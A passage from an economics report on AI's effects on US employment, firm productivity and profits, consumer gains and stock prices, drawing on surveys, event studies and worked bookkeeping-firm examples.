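The estimates compare firms with one another, so they cannot show how many jobs agents have eliminated across the economy. If someone whom one company doesn't hire finds work at a less exposed or privately owned company, total employment may not change. The sample covers only about 18% of US job postings. Postings can also fall without any loss of jobs, because a company advertises less when fewer of its staff quit, and the study doesn't track headcount.

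The meaning of the agentic beta is also uncertain. The 26 weeks before the Claude Code release began in the spring of 2025, when new tariffs shook share prices and agents accounted for a small part of OpenRouter's traffic. Agentic tokens jumped from 0.6 trillion in April to 1.5 trillion in May, then fell to 0.8 trillion in June. A few heavy users could cause such swings on one service, and investors had little reason to react to them. Some betas may therefore reflect how firms responded to tariffs or other news in the same weeks. The lack of a hiring gap before October makes this less likely, but tariff costs could also have begun to affect firms' hiring that autumn.

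The pattern of declines would be surprising if agents were directly replacing staff. Postings for production, transportation and warehouse jobs fell by 2.8% per standard deviation of beta, about as much as the 2.7% for sales and office jobs, even though coding agents do little warehouse work. The effect was largest at health companies and close to zero at technology companies, which were among the earliest to use agents. Three existing measures of how much of an occupation's work AI can do also did not predict where postings fell.

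One possible reason is that managers who expected agents to save labor slowed recruitment everywhere, before they knew which jobs they could do without. Another is that exposed firms had a separate reason to hire less. The agentic beta by itself explained less than 1% of the variation between firms in the growth of job postings. The study is still better evidence about agents than the fall in young programmers' employment since 2022, because it begins long after the pandemic hiring boom and the first increases in interest rates.

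### What official figures can show

The monthly survey of employers covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, and it sorts workplaces by their main activity. An electrician who works for a contractor counts as a construction worker even if every job is at a data center, while one who works for herself doesn't appear at all. Jobs lost to AI appear in the industry of the company that used it. These are the year-over-year changes to October 2026 in some industries with a lot of office work:

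| Industry | Change in jobs |
|---|---|
| Insurance | −89,700 (−3.0%) |
| Computer systems design | −25,600 (−1.1%) |
| Publishing, including software | −23,500 (−2.6%) |
| Business support, such as call centers | −21,300 (−3.3%) |
| Accounting and bookkeeping | −500 (0.0%) |
| Legal services | +22,800 (1.9%) |
| Management and technical consulting | +45,700 (2.5%) |

Chatbots and agents can do some of the work in all of these industries, yet employment rose in two of them and was flat in a third. AI may be reducing employment in insurance, but the survey doesn't record why an employer has fewer staff.

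Soto and colleagues suggest tracking layoffs and job openings in the information sector, which includes software publishing and data processing. Layoffs there could be a sign that AI is displacing workers, and openings could show new kinds of work. But most programming-intensive jobs are in professional and technical services, so data from the information sector alone would miss many of them. Layoff data would also miss the slow hiring that has affected young workers, so hires and youth unemployment are more useful measures.

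A separate survey of households covers age and occupation, but its October 2026 figures can't be compared with those from a year earlier because a government shutdown prevented the October 2025 survey. Unemployment in the information sector was 6.4% in October 2026, compared with 3.7% for private-sector employees overall. The gap is consistent with AI displacing workers, but also with a slow recovery from over-hiring.

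The newest jobs release, for November, shows that one month of data can reveal little. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the economy lost 6,000 jobs while construction added 8,000 and manufacturing added 13,000, and credits AI investment for the growth in manufacturing. But *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that employment changed little or not at all in every major industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considers a monthly change in total employment statistically significant only if it reaches about 122,000 jobs.

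Revisions to monthly job estimates can be larger than the job changes themselves. September's gain was first estimated at 29,000 jobs, and a month later at 60,000. Gould's *A weakening labor market* reports that the November release then cut September's gain by 57,000, to about 3,000, and October's figure by 21,000.

Slow job growth in November isn't clearly due to AI either. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links it to high interest rates and inflation. The labor force also shrank by about a million people over the year, and unemployment edged down to 4.0%. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, thinks employers cannot add many jobs because most people who want one already have one.

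Wage data help to separate these explanations. When employers want more workers, jobs and pay tend to rise together, as they have in construction. When fewer people are available, pay tends to rise but employment doesn't. If AI were displacing workers on a large scale, jobs and pay growth would both weaken in the occupations most exposed to it. Pay growth across the economy slowed to 3.0% in November, below inflation, but that average includes nurses and truck drivers as well as programmers. A clearer test would compare pay for the same job and level of experience, because an industry's average pay can rise when it stops hiring beginners, even if nobody gets a raise.

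## Gains to the firms that use AI and to their customers

A supplier earns its profit when it delivers a server, but a firm that uses AI must first turn faster work into lower costs or more sales. Competition may then force it to pass the gain on to customers. Flat profits at firms that use AI can therefore mean either that the tools achieve little or that customers receive most of the benefit.

### From a faster task to a higher profit

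A hypothetical bookkeeping firm has 1,000 small-business clients. It charges each client $2,000 a year and spends $1,200 on staff and $600 on everything else, leaving a profit of $200 per client, or $200,000 in total. The bookkeepers spend half their hours entering and matching transactions. An AI tool cuts that work by 60%, which frees 30% of their total time, but they spend 5% of their total time checking its output. The firm therefore saves a quarter of its staff time, worth $300,000 a year. Since the tool costs $50,000, the owner could be $250,000 better off.

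The time saving is the step with the best evidence. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for writing assignments by 40%. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems a software company's customer-support staff resolved per hour by 15%. Both results are causal, because Noy and Zhang assigned ChatGPT at random, and the software company gave the assistant to some staff before others, which allowed a comparison between the two groups.

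Speeding up one task may do little for the firm as a whole. Soto and colleagues note that a 10% improvement on one task doesn't bring a proportional gain if the bottleneck is elsewhere. At the bookkeeping firm, a partner may have to approve every client's accounts. If the partner is already working full time, the firm can't take on more clients, however fast the bookkeepers work.

When AI saves staff time, a firm's cost per client doesn't fall until it serves more clients with the same staff or employs fewer people. Bookkeepers, for example, might instead use the time to answer clients' questions more carefully, which improves the service but raises profit only if clients stay longer, pay more or recommend the firm. Many companies seem to have saved time without yet raising profit. In a McKinsey survey described in FM magazine's *Companies' financial value from AI holds firm in 2026*, 80%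 of respondents said AI had improved individual productivity, but most companies had yet to see earnings grow as a result.

Even if AI lowers a bookkeeping firm's costs, the owner may not keep the savings. The bookkeepers can ask for a raise, the AI company can charge more for its tool, and clients can demand a discount. Danish workers, at least, had apparently gained little by 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbots had almost no effect on their earnings. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Firm Data on AI*, alongside their own survey of executives.

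### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau tracks AI use in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a pool of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share had reached about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

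In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking firms about AI use in any business function, including marketing and office work. The share of firms reporting AI use jumped to 17.3% because of the new wording, so figures from before and after the change aren't comparable. By early October 2026 the share had risen to 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is slightly higher than the 23.0% of firms that in late April had expected to use AI within six months, according to Census figures that Yu and colleagues cite.

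Large firms are the most likely to use AI. Willison's averages of the six surveys up to October 4, 2026 show how adoption varies with size:

| Employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

The national share gives a two-person bakery the same weight as a supermarket chain. Most firms are small, so the share of Americans who work at a firm that uses AI is higher than 24.6%. Another change of wording could soon make the survey's results harder to compare over time. Since October 19, following an executive order, its questions have used the term "Super Intelligence", with an explanation that this is the new name for AI.

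Yotzov and colleagues found much higher adoption, at 78% of American firms. They asked executives to choose from a list of technologies that included image generation, machine learning and robotics, while the Census Bureau asks a single yes-or-no question about the previous two weeks. With the list in front of them, executives probably reported uses they would otherwise have overlooked. But the executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% of them didn't use it at all.

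Spending is also low at most firms. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report that the median small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median firm with at least 500 workers expected to spend $258. Most of the money goes to subscriptions, services and training. Firms that spend this little may benefit from AI, but they probably aren't reorganizing their business around it.

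### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed the productivity J-curve, whose early dip comes partly from accounting. Cleaning up records, retraining staff and changing who does what are investments because they bring returns over several years, but accountants mostly treat them as ordinary costs.

The bookkeeping firm might see these results over three years:

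| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff costs saved | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of the tool | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of retraining and reorganization | $150,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Profit, compared with $200,000 before | $100,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 |

The project looks like a mistake after one year, and it hasn't earned more than it cost until the third. The third year's figures are also misleading, because the whole gain appears as the result of that year's work when much of it comes from the earlier reorganization.

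McElheran and others found that American factories often had trouble fitting industrial AI into their existing methods, and that productivity improved as they invested in data, training and new processes, according to *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025).

Yu and colleagues looked for the curve in the profits of S&P 500 companies. They scored each company's AI adoption from 1 to 5 in every year from 2016 to 2025, then compared its net profit margin at different scores, after allowing for changes that affected all companies in a given year. Outside the technology sector, margins were 2.7 percentage points lower with AI in particular products or processes than with no adoption, and 12.6 points higher with deep integration.

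The gain is too large to credit to AI alone. The average margin in the sample was about 12%, so crediting AI with the whole gain would mean that deep integration doubled a typical company's profits. The estimate also rests on only 19 non-technology companies, so one or two unusually good years could change it a lot. When the economists compared companies only with others in the same broad sector and year, the early dip shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant, though the later gain remained. These results are correlations, and they may partly reflect that companies expecting to benefit most from AI have the most reason to reorganize around it.

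Most financial companies haven't reached the stage at which Yu and colleagues find higher margins. In 2025, 85% of the banks and 61% of the insurers in the S&P 500 were using AI in particular products or processes without yet stressing its financial results, and none had integrated it deeply. If the J-curve describes these companies correctly, their margins should improve as they integrate AI more deeply. But a tool that doesn't work very well would also produce low returns. Following the same companies for several more years would help distinguish these explanations. Under the J-curve, profits should recover at companies that completed the reorganization, but not at those that only bought subscriptions.

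### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, instead of relying on company accounts. Central banks helped recruit most of the panels, and staff checked that respondents held the jobs they claimed.

The executives' answers imply that AI raised sales per employee by an average of only 0.29% over the past three years, because 89% of the executives reported no effect. The executives also reported almost no effect on employment. The 0.29% average is rough. Executives chose among five answers, from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%, and the economists counted changes of up to 5% as 2.5% and larger ones as 7.5%. A firm that gained 1% therefore counts as having gained 2.5%, and one that gained 0.3% may have answered that nothing changed.

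The executives expected a larger gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and the Americans among them expected 2.3%. Their forecasts deserve some weight because executives in the same panels have predicted their firms' sales and employment well. But even managers with years of experience forecasting sales have had little practice forecasting the effects of AI.

Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat the survey twice a year. In the summer 2026 wave, nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries said AI had added about 0.2% a year to productivity over the past three years. That is about twice the pace in the winter survey, though the addition of Canada, Mexico and South Africa may account for some of the difference. The executives expected AI to add 0.6% a year over the next three years. American firms planned to spend an average of $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026. This average is far above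 the medians that Baslandze and colleagues found because 2% of firms accounted for more than half of the total.

Baslandze and colleagues questioned 734 finance executives near the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had changed each firm's revenue and employment, and calculated:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

Large firms expected AI to raise revenue by 1.8% and reduce employment by 0.7% in 2026, which implies productivity growth of 2.5%. Across all firms, the implied productivity gain was 0.6% in 2025, and executives expected 1.8% in 2026. That one-year forecast is higher than the figure Yotzov and colleagues found for three years, perhaps because the two surveys offered different ranges of answers and reached different firms.

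When asked directly about output per worker, the same executives gave much higher estimates, saying AI had raised it by about 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap arises because better work takes time to bring in revenue. In support, they note that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026. But the 2026 figures were forecasts, and executives who overestimated AI's effect on output in 2025 could also have been too optimistic about revenue in 2026.

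Implied productivity growth in 2025 was 0.8 percentage points higher at firms that rated product development an important reason to invest in AI than at similar firms that didn't. The difference was the same for reaching and serving customers. Firms that mainly wanted to cut labor costs did no better than the rest. These are correlations too, and adding up the gains that firms report could overstate the total, because some gains come at other firms' expense. If a furniture shop uses AI to write better advertisements, some of its new customers would otherwise have gone to another shop, which is unlikely to report that AI lowered its sales.

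Even a well-informed manager can only guess what sales would have been without AI, so executives' answers aren't causal estimates. The winter surveys also took place early in the spread of AI agents, so they provide little evidence of what firms now gain from those agents.

### Gains that spread when workers change jobs

Firms can benefit from AI investment that someone else paid for. When a retailer hires a data scientist from Amazon, it gets some of what that person learned at Amazon's expense. Economists call such a benefit a spillover. Wang and colleagues measured it by following AI specialists from one employer to the next in about 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023.

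One study of 3,502 listed companies looked at the firms from which each company had hired AI specialists, and calculated the average share of AI specialists at those firms. Companies that recruited from more AI-intensive firms had slightly higher sales than their own materials, capital and staff would predict. If the firms a company hired from had twice the share of AI specialists, its sales were about 0.35% higher.

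Earlier studies found larger spillovers from information technology (IT) workers in general, but those workers made up about 2% of the workforce, compared with about 0.2% for AI specialists. Wang and colleagues estimate that, relative to their numbers, AI specialists brought two to three times as much benefit as IT workers in general.

The estimate comes closer to a causal result than the correlations in Yu and colleagues' data, but it doesn't establish causation, because well-managed companies may both sell more and attract people from leading AI firms. To reduce this problem, Wang and colleagues used differences between states in how strictly courts enforce noncompete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a competitor. Enforcement affects who can change jobs but should have no direct effect on the hiring company's sales. They still found a spillover, but the estimate was considerably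 larger, and they rely only on its direction. They acknowledge that conclusive causal evidence is hard to get from data like these.

They also conclude that the benefit comes mainly from hiring people who worked at "flat" firms with few layers of management. This claim rests on a weak measure of flatness. It divides a firm's total employees by its number of management levels, which is at most 12, so a company with 100,000 employees will almost always look flatter than one with 500. The result may instead mean that AI specialists learn more at large companies. Because the data end in 2023, the study mostly covers older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict demand or recommend products.

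### Productivity by industry

If AI is raising productivity across the economy, the gain should show first in industries where it can do much of the work. Soto and colleagues sorted American industries into three groups and compared inflation-adjusted output per hour:

| Exposure to AI | Industries |
|---|---|
| High | Information, finance, professional and business services |
| Medium | Manufacturing, wholesale and retail trade, education and health |
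| Low | Construction, utilities, transportation and warehousing, leisure and hospitality |

As of July 2026, productivity was growing faster in industries more exposed to AI. But growth in all three groups of industries had been fairly steady over time, so the difference may have little to do with AI. Software companies, for example, were improving their productivity faster than hotels long before ChatGPT. A widening gap would be better evidence of an effect from AI, but something else could have helped finance and software in the same years.

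Executives' reports show the same ranking of industries. British information and communications firms told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had raised their productivity by 0.8% over three years, and professional and scientific firms reported 0.5%. In the American survey by Baslandze and colleagues, firms in finance and high-skill services expected gains of more than 2% in 2026 alone. Even those gains would be hard to spot in national data, because productivity often moves by more than that between quarters for other reasons.

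Forecasts for the whole economy vary widely. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add at most 0.66% to US productivity over ten years, while Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated 1.5 percentage points a year. The two estimates aren't quite comparable, because Acemoglu's measure excludes gains from giving workers more equipment. American executives' winter forecast falls between them, at 2.3% over three years, or about 0.8% a year.

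### When every rival adopts the same tool

Suppose the bookkeeping firm has nine competitors in its city with the same size, prices and costs. At first it is the only one with the AI tool, and it keeps its price at $2,000. Then the other nine buy the tool, and competition for clients pushes the price down until each firm earns what it did before it had the tool.

| | Before AI | One firm uses AI | All ten use AI |
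|---|---|---|---|
| Price per client | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,750 |
| First adopter's cost per client | $1,800 | $1,550 | $1,550 |
| First adopter's profit | $200,000 | $450,000 | $200,000 |
| Profit of all ten firms | $2 million | $2.25 million | $2 million |
| Clients' yearly savings | $0 | $0 | $2.5 million |

AI is worth ten times as much in the last column as in the middle one, but the industry's profits have returned to their original level. The whole benefit has gone to 10,000 small businesses. A restaurant that has never used AI now pays $250 less for its bookkeeping. It may keep the savings or, if other restaurants save as much, pass them on to its customers.

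The bookkeepers had no real choice about adopting the tool, because a firm without it would still have costs of $1,800 per client and would lose $50 on each at the new price. A researcher who compared that firm with its rivals would find that AI users earned $250 more per client. The estimate would be correct for one firm, but multiplying it by the number of firms would give a large rise in industry profits that never happened. The higher margins that Yu and colleagues found at deep adopters can't be scaled up to an industry total in this way either, even if AI caused them.

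Falling prices can hide productivity gains too. With a quarter less staff time per client, each bookkeeper serves 33% more clients. Revenue per worker also rises 33% if the price stays at $2,000, but only 17% if the price falls to $1,750. Yu and colleagues measure productivity with revenue, as do Baslandze and colleagues, so both studies would miss half of this gain. Soto and colleagues warn of the same problem in official data on services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue.

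How much customers gain depends on how hard firms compete. Changing bookkeepers is a nuisance, so many clients may stay with a firm that cuts its price by only $100. A firm with unusual data or skills may have an advantage that rivals can't buy. If all ten firms depend on a single AI company, it could raise the price of its tool from $50 per client to almost $300 and take nearly the whole saving. Competition between AI companies makes that less likely, because the bookkeepers can switch to a cheaper model.

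### How much customers keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the gains from innovation in American nonfarm business between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices.

Nordhaus treated productivity growth as the gain from innovation, and profits above a normal return on capital as the innovators' share. By these measures, innovators at first captured about 7% of the gain, and Nordhaus judged that their extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up. A simple formula shows how this leads to such a low figure. If the benefit of an innovation lasts forever and people discount future gains by 9% a year, the innovators' share of the total is:

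7% × 9 ÷ (9 + 20) = about 2.2%

The answer depends heavily on both assumptions. If AI innovators captured 30% of the gain at first and their extra profit shrank by 10% a year, they would keep about 14%. The high margins at Nvidia and Micron suggest that some AI suppliers are now capturing much more than 7%, though those margins could fall as competitors expand. Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century and all kinds of innovation, and some innovators, such as drug companies with strong patents, surely kept far more than others. The figure is a reason to expect customers to receive most of the value of AI in the long run, but it can't be used to forecast their share.

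Some people already benefit from AI directly, by using chatbots themselves. For *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. Users' answers averaged $98. Over 12 months and 82 million users, that puts the value to users at about $97 billion for 2024. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the figure at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

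These estimates are much larger than what households pay. Knightley's figures on subscriptions imply spending of about $1 billion a year, and GDP misses most of the difference because it counts what people spend rather than the most they would have paid. But the estimates may be too high, because people usually demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a few very high answers can raise the average a lot.

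Investors and business customers also pay for part of this consumer surplus, because most people use chatbots for free. If OpenAI charged a user $20 a month for a service they now get for free and value at $98, the user's surplus would fall to $78 and the other $20 would become OpenAI's revenue. Chatbots would be just as useful, but more of their value would show up in company accounts and GDP.

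## How AI changes share prices in other sectors

News about AI can raise share prices in one sector and lower them in another. Cheaper software, for example, helps the companies that buy it and hurts those that sell it.

### What a share is worth

A share is worth the sum of the payments its owner expects, with each one discounted to today. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year would pay $100 now for $108 in a year. If the payments grow at a constant rate forever, the sum simplifies to:

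price = next year's payment ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

This is the Gordon growth model, a 1950s adaptation of a formula that John Burr Williams published in 1938, according to Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025). Suppose a share will pay $5 next year, and investors use a discount rate of 8% and expect growth of 3%. The denominator is 5%, so the price is $100. If the discount rate rises to 9%, the denominator becomes 6% and the price falls about 17% to $83, even though next year's payment is the same.

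Only about $21 of the original $100 comes from the first five years of payments. This year's profit therefore matters mainly for what it tells investors about later years. AI can change any term in the formula:

| Effect of AI | Next year's payment | Discount rate | Growth rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | 8% | 3% | $100 |
| Savings permanently raise payments by 4% | $5.20 | 8% | 3% | $104 |
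| Investors fear new competitors | $5.00 | 8% | 1% | $71 |
| Interest rates rise | $5.00 | 9% | 3% | $83 |

A supplier's share price depends on how long investors expect the orders to last. In the example, an extra $1 a year for five years adds only about $4 to the share price. If investors expect payments to stay 20% higher permanently, the price rises by $20.

### Separating AI news from other news

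An event study measures how share prices react to a piece of news. Economists first estimate a company's market beta, which is how much its shares usually move when the whole market moves by 1%. They then calculate:

abnormal return = actual return − (market beta × market return)

If a software company has a market beta of 1.2 and its shares fall 6% on a day when the market falls 2%, its abnormal return is −3.6%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns on the days around the news.

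The result is misleading if other news arrives on the same days, or if investors expected the AI news and had already reacted. Choosing dates because shares moved on them exaggerates the effect. Share prices of companies in the same industry also tend to move together, so 30 software companies provide much less evidence than 30 unrelated ones.

Event studies can also miss gains from AI that have spread to all companies, because they subtract the market's return from each company's return. If AI news raises every share by 2%, no company has an abnormal return. The studies can show which companies gained more than others, but not whether companies gained overall.

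### The release of ChatGPT

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) ran the best-known event study of AI, *Generative AI and Firm Values*. They took 19,265 task descriptions from a database of American occupations and used a language model to rate whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. They scored tasks that would also need additional software or image processing separately. They then combined the scores for each occupation and calculated each company's exposure, using online employee profiles to estimate how many people it employed in each occupation. IBM had the highest exposure among the largest US companies.

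They then built a portfolio that buys shares in the most exposed fifth of companies and sells short the least exposed fifth, so it profits if the first group does better. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by about 0.4% a day, or roughly 4% in total. By the end of March 2023, the portfolio had gained more than 9%. In the formula above, a 4% gain requires investors to raise their forecast of annual growth by only about 0.2 percentage points.

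The gap also appeared between companies in the same industry. Financial shares did poorly as a group, but the more exposed financial companies did much better than the less exposed ones. In real estate, the more exposed companies did worse, perhaps because investors expected new competitors. Exposure made no significant difference in mining or building construction, where much of the work is manual.

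A later version, *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), put the daily gap at 0.44% and found a larger effect at companies with more data. Investors were probably reacting more to expected savings than to expected sales. Dessaint (2025) notes in *Discussion of “Generative AI and Firm Values”* that analysts raised their earnings forecasts for exposed companies but not their sales forecasts.

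Interest rates are a rival explanation. On the day ChatGPT was released, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell signaled smaller rate increases, and US shares jumped. The more exposed companies had fewer physical assets and higher valuations. Investors often value such companies for distant profits, which gain the most value when rates fall. Comparing companies within an industry reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), Schubert points to another rise in the portfolio after GPT-4's release. This supports the AI explanation, but GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, and that failure also moved share prices sharply.

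### Software shares in February 2026

By early 2026 investors were more worried about which companies AI would hurt. Anthropic had released plugins for Claude Cowork, its AI assistant for office work. The first 11 covered fields such as sales, finance, law and customer support, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. A company could connect the assistant to its customer records and teach it how its sales staff work. Investors feared that companies would need less of the software they were paying for.

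Software shares fell sharply in early February. In *Looking past big tech in US Equities*, Barnes and Raghavan attribute the fall to fears of AI disruption. Share prices can fall sharply even if no customers have left, because investors may expect slower growth. In the example above, lowering expected growth from 3% to 1% cuts the price by 29%.

Borri and colleagues report in their agents study that Green, Li and Papanikolaou found that shares in companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally underperformed around the plugins' launch. This fits a fear of competition, since an AI assistant can replace a digital report more easily than it can replace a truck.

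Later that month, Anthropic announced plugins for more kinds of work (Gizmodo, *Anthropic’s Claude Comes for Knowledge Work as Markets Freak Out*). *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines 31 companies over the three trading days around February 24. Eight sold services for old computer systems, 16 were financial companies that relied heavily on such systems, and seven were software or infrastructure companies included for comparison. The service vendors' abnormal returns were 2.6 percentage points lower than the other companies', after adjusting for each company's dependence on old systems. With so few companies, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

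Returns had no significant relation to how much a company depended on old systems. If AI makes those systems cheaper to maintain, the banks that use them should save what the vendors lose, but the savings may be too small to see in a bank's share price. Saving $100 million on maintenance would raise the profit of a bank that earns $10 billion a year by only 1%, while the same $100 million might be a large part of a vendor's revenue.

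Another sell-off in 2026 followed an essay about a hypothetical future in which AI agents eliminate office jobs fast enough to weaken consumer spending. The Financial Times linked the fall to anxiety about AI rather than new problems at particular companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank called the essay's "vibes-to-substance ratio" undeniably high, but added that it could still turn out to be right. The sell-off is evidence of how nervous investors were, but it is weak evidence of what AI could do.

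### Suppliers' orders and interest rates

Other sectors gained while investors doubted the large technology companies. Barnes and Raghavan write that from the end of October 2025 to early February 2026, shares in smaller and cheaper companies did better than those of large, fast-growing ones. Industrial companies and electric utilities benefited because investors wanted to own other parts of the AI buildout. Financial companies benefited from a wider gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which helps banks that borrow for short periods and lend for long ones.

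A rise in share prices outside technology can reflect both hopes for AI orders and changes unrelated to AI, neither of which is a gain from using AI. For example, smaller companies tend to do better than large ones when interest rates fall, because they have weaker finances and less access to capital.

The 10-year US government bond rate rose by about 1 percentage point in the year to October 2026, and AI borrowing is one disputed cause. If investors raised their discount rates by the same amount, from 8% to 9%, and expected the same payments, a share with no expected growth would lose 11% of its value, and one with expected growth of 5% a year would lose 25%. A fall in software shares during such a period may therefore partly reflect higher interest rates, even if software companies' customers never buy an AI agent.

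### Measuring exposure from share prices

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, apply the method behind the agentic betas to AI use in general. A company's AI beta measures how its shares move with a combined measure of weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users on OpenRouter. They compare the later returns of the fifth of companies with the highest AI betas and the fifth with the lowest, using data from January 2024 to April 2026.

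| Comparison | Extra return at the most exposed companies, per week |
|---|---|
| Before adjustments | 0.60% |
| After adjusting for company size, profitability and similar traits | 0.53% |
| With AI betas that allow for movements in technology shares | 0.49% |
| With AI betas that allow for movements in chip shares | 0.35% |
| Leaving out weeks when leading AI companies released major models | 0.34% |

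An extra 0.60% a week compounds to about 37% a year. This gap shrinks by about two-fifths when the betas control for movements in chip shares, so it partly reflects the AI buildout. In the five days around major releases by the leading AI companies, shares with high AI betas beat those with low betas by 1.7%, or 0.9% after adjustments.

Share prices well beyond the technology sector also move with AI use. Retailers had the most positive AI betas, while health companies and makers of nondurable goods had the most negative. But a beta doesn't show why a share moves with AI use. Investors may expect a retailer to save money with AI, or they may buy retail and AI shares in the same weeks because they are optimistic about the economy.

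This method and task scoring also give different answers about which work is exposed. Eisfeldt and colleagues gave some of the highest scores to non-routine analytical work. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski found lower AI betas where such work is common, and higher ones where jobs involve more communication and persuasion. Existing task-based scores explained less than 2% of the variation in their measure across occupations, probably because task scores measure what AI can do, while share prices also depend on who keeps the gain. Babina (2026) warns more generally in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that different measures of AI capture different things and can lead to different conclusions.

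Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski note that OpenRouter probably has an unusually large share of developers and sophisticated users, and that the returns come from an early, fast-moving period. High past returns may mean that investors kept raising their expectations for the same companies, which can't continue indefinitely.

### Higher valuations without clearly higher earnings

A study of AI specialists' job moves can be used to compare what investors expect with what companies earn. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It ranks companies with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. A company scores highly if it attracts people from other high-scoring companies.

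A company whose score rose by one standard deviation had an enterprise value about 2.3% higher the next year, after allowing for its assets, its workforce and the number of AI specialists it employed. Enterprise value is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash. Earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization were about 1.3% higher, but that estimate was not significant at the usual 5% level. Chance could explain the difference between the two estimates.

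The same study followed companies that rose sharply in the ranking between 2013 and 2019. In the following years, their enterprise values averaged about 10% higher than those of similar companies, and their revenue grew too. Earnings didn't clearly rise, and neither staff costs nor production costs fell relative to revenue.

Investors may have been right to expect profits that take years to arrive, as the productivity J-curve would predict, or they may have been too optimistic. Li and colleagues acknowledge a third possibility, that better business prospects attract both talented staff and investors. Most of the data predate generative AI, so the study can't show whether today's valuations are justified.

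### When new technology lowers the value of existing companies

New technology can reduce the stock market's value before it raises output. In *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (1999), Jeremy Greenwood and Boyan Jovanovic argue that new companies often develop a technology while still private. Investors see that it threatens the old companies, whose shares fall at once. The gains reach the stock market only when the new companies go public or a listed company buys them.

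Suppose investors learn that a private startup will take half the profits of the company in the first example, starting in 11 years. The company's share price falls from $100 to about $69 today, although its profits won't change for a decade. Share indexes don't include the startup's gain, because the startup is private.

Greenwood and Jovanovic developed the theory to explain the US stock market of the 1970s. Jovanovic (2000) reports in *Technology and the Stock Market* that the market's value fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed low for a decade. Its value reached 132% of GDP by 1996, but companies already trading in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001) conclude in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* that investors realized in the early 1970s that existing companies weren't ready for computers.

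The obvious alternative explanation for the fall in share prices is the oil shock of 1973. Jovanovic replies that oil was a small part of companies' costs, and that shares in industries that used a lot of oil fell no more than others. Shares in industries that relied heavily on information technology fell most. This is good evidence against a simple oil explanation, but inflation and higher interest rates could also have lowered share prices. It is also hard to believe that investors in 1973 foresaw so much of what personal computers would do.

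The fall in software shares in February 2026 fits the theory closely. Anthropic was a private company whose product threatened listed companies, and the listed companies' shares fell before their profits did. The theory fits the market as a whole much less well. In the 1970s, most of the eventual winners were not yet listed, but Nvidia, Alphabet and many other companies that gain from AI spending already are. Alphabet and Amazon also own stakes in Anthropic. Large companies are among the heaviest investors in AI, whereas Jovanovic thinks large companies in the 1970s resisted computers.

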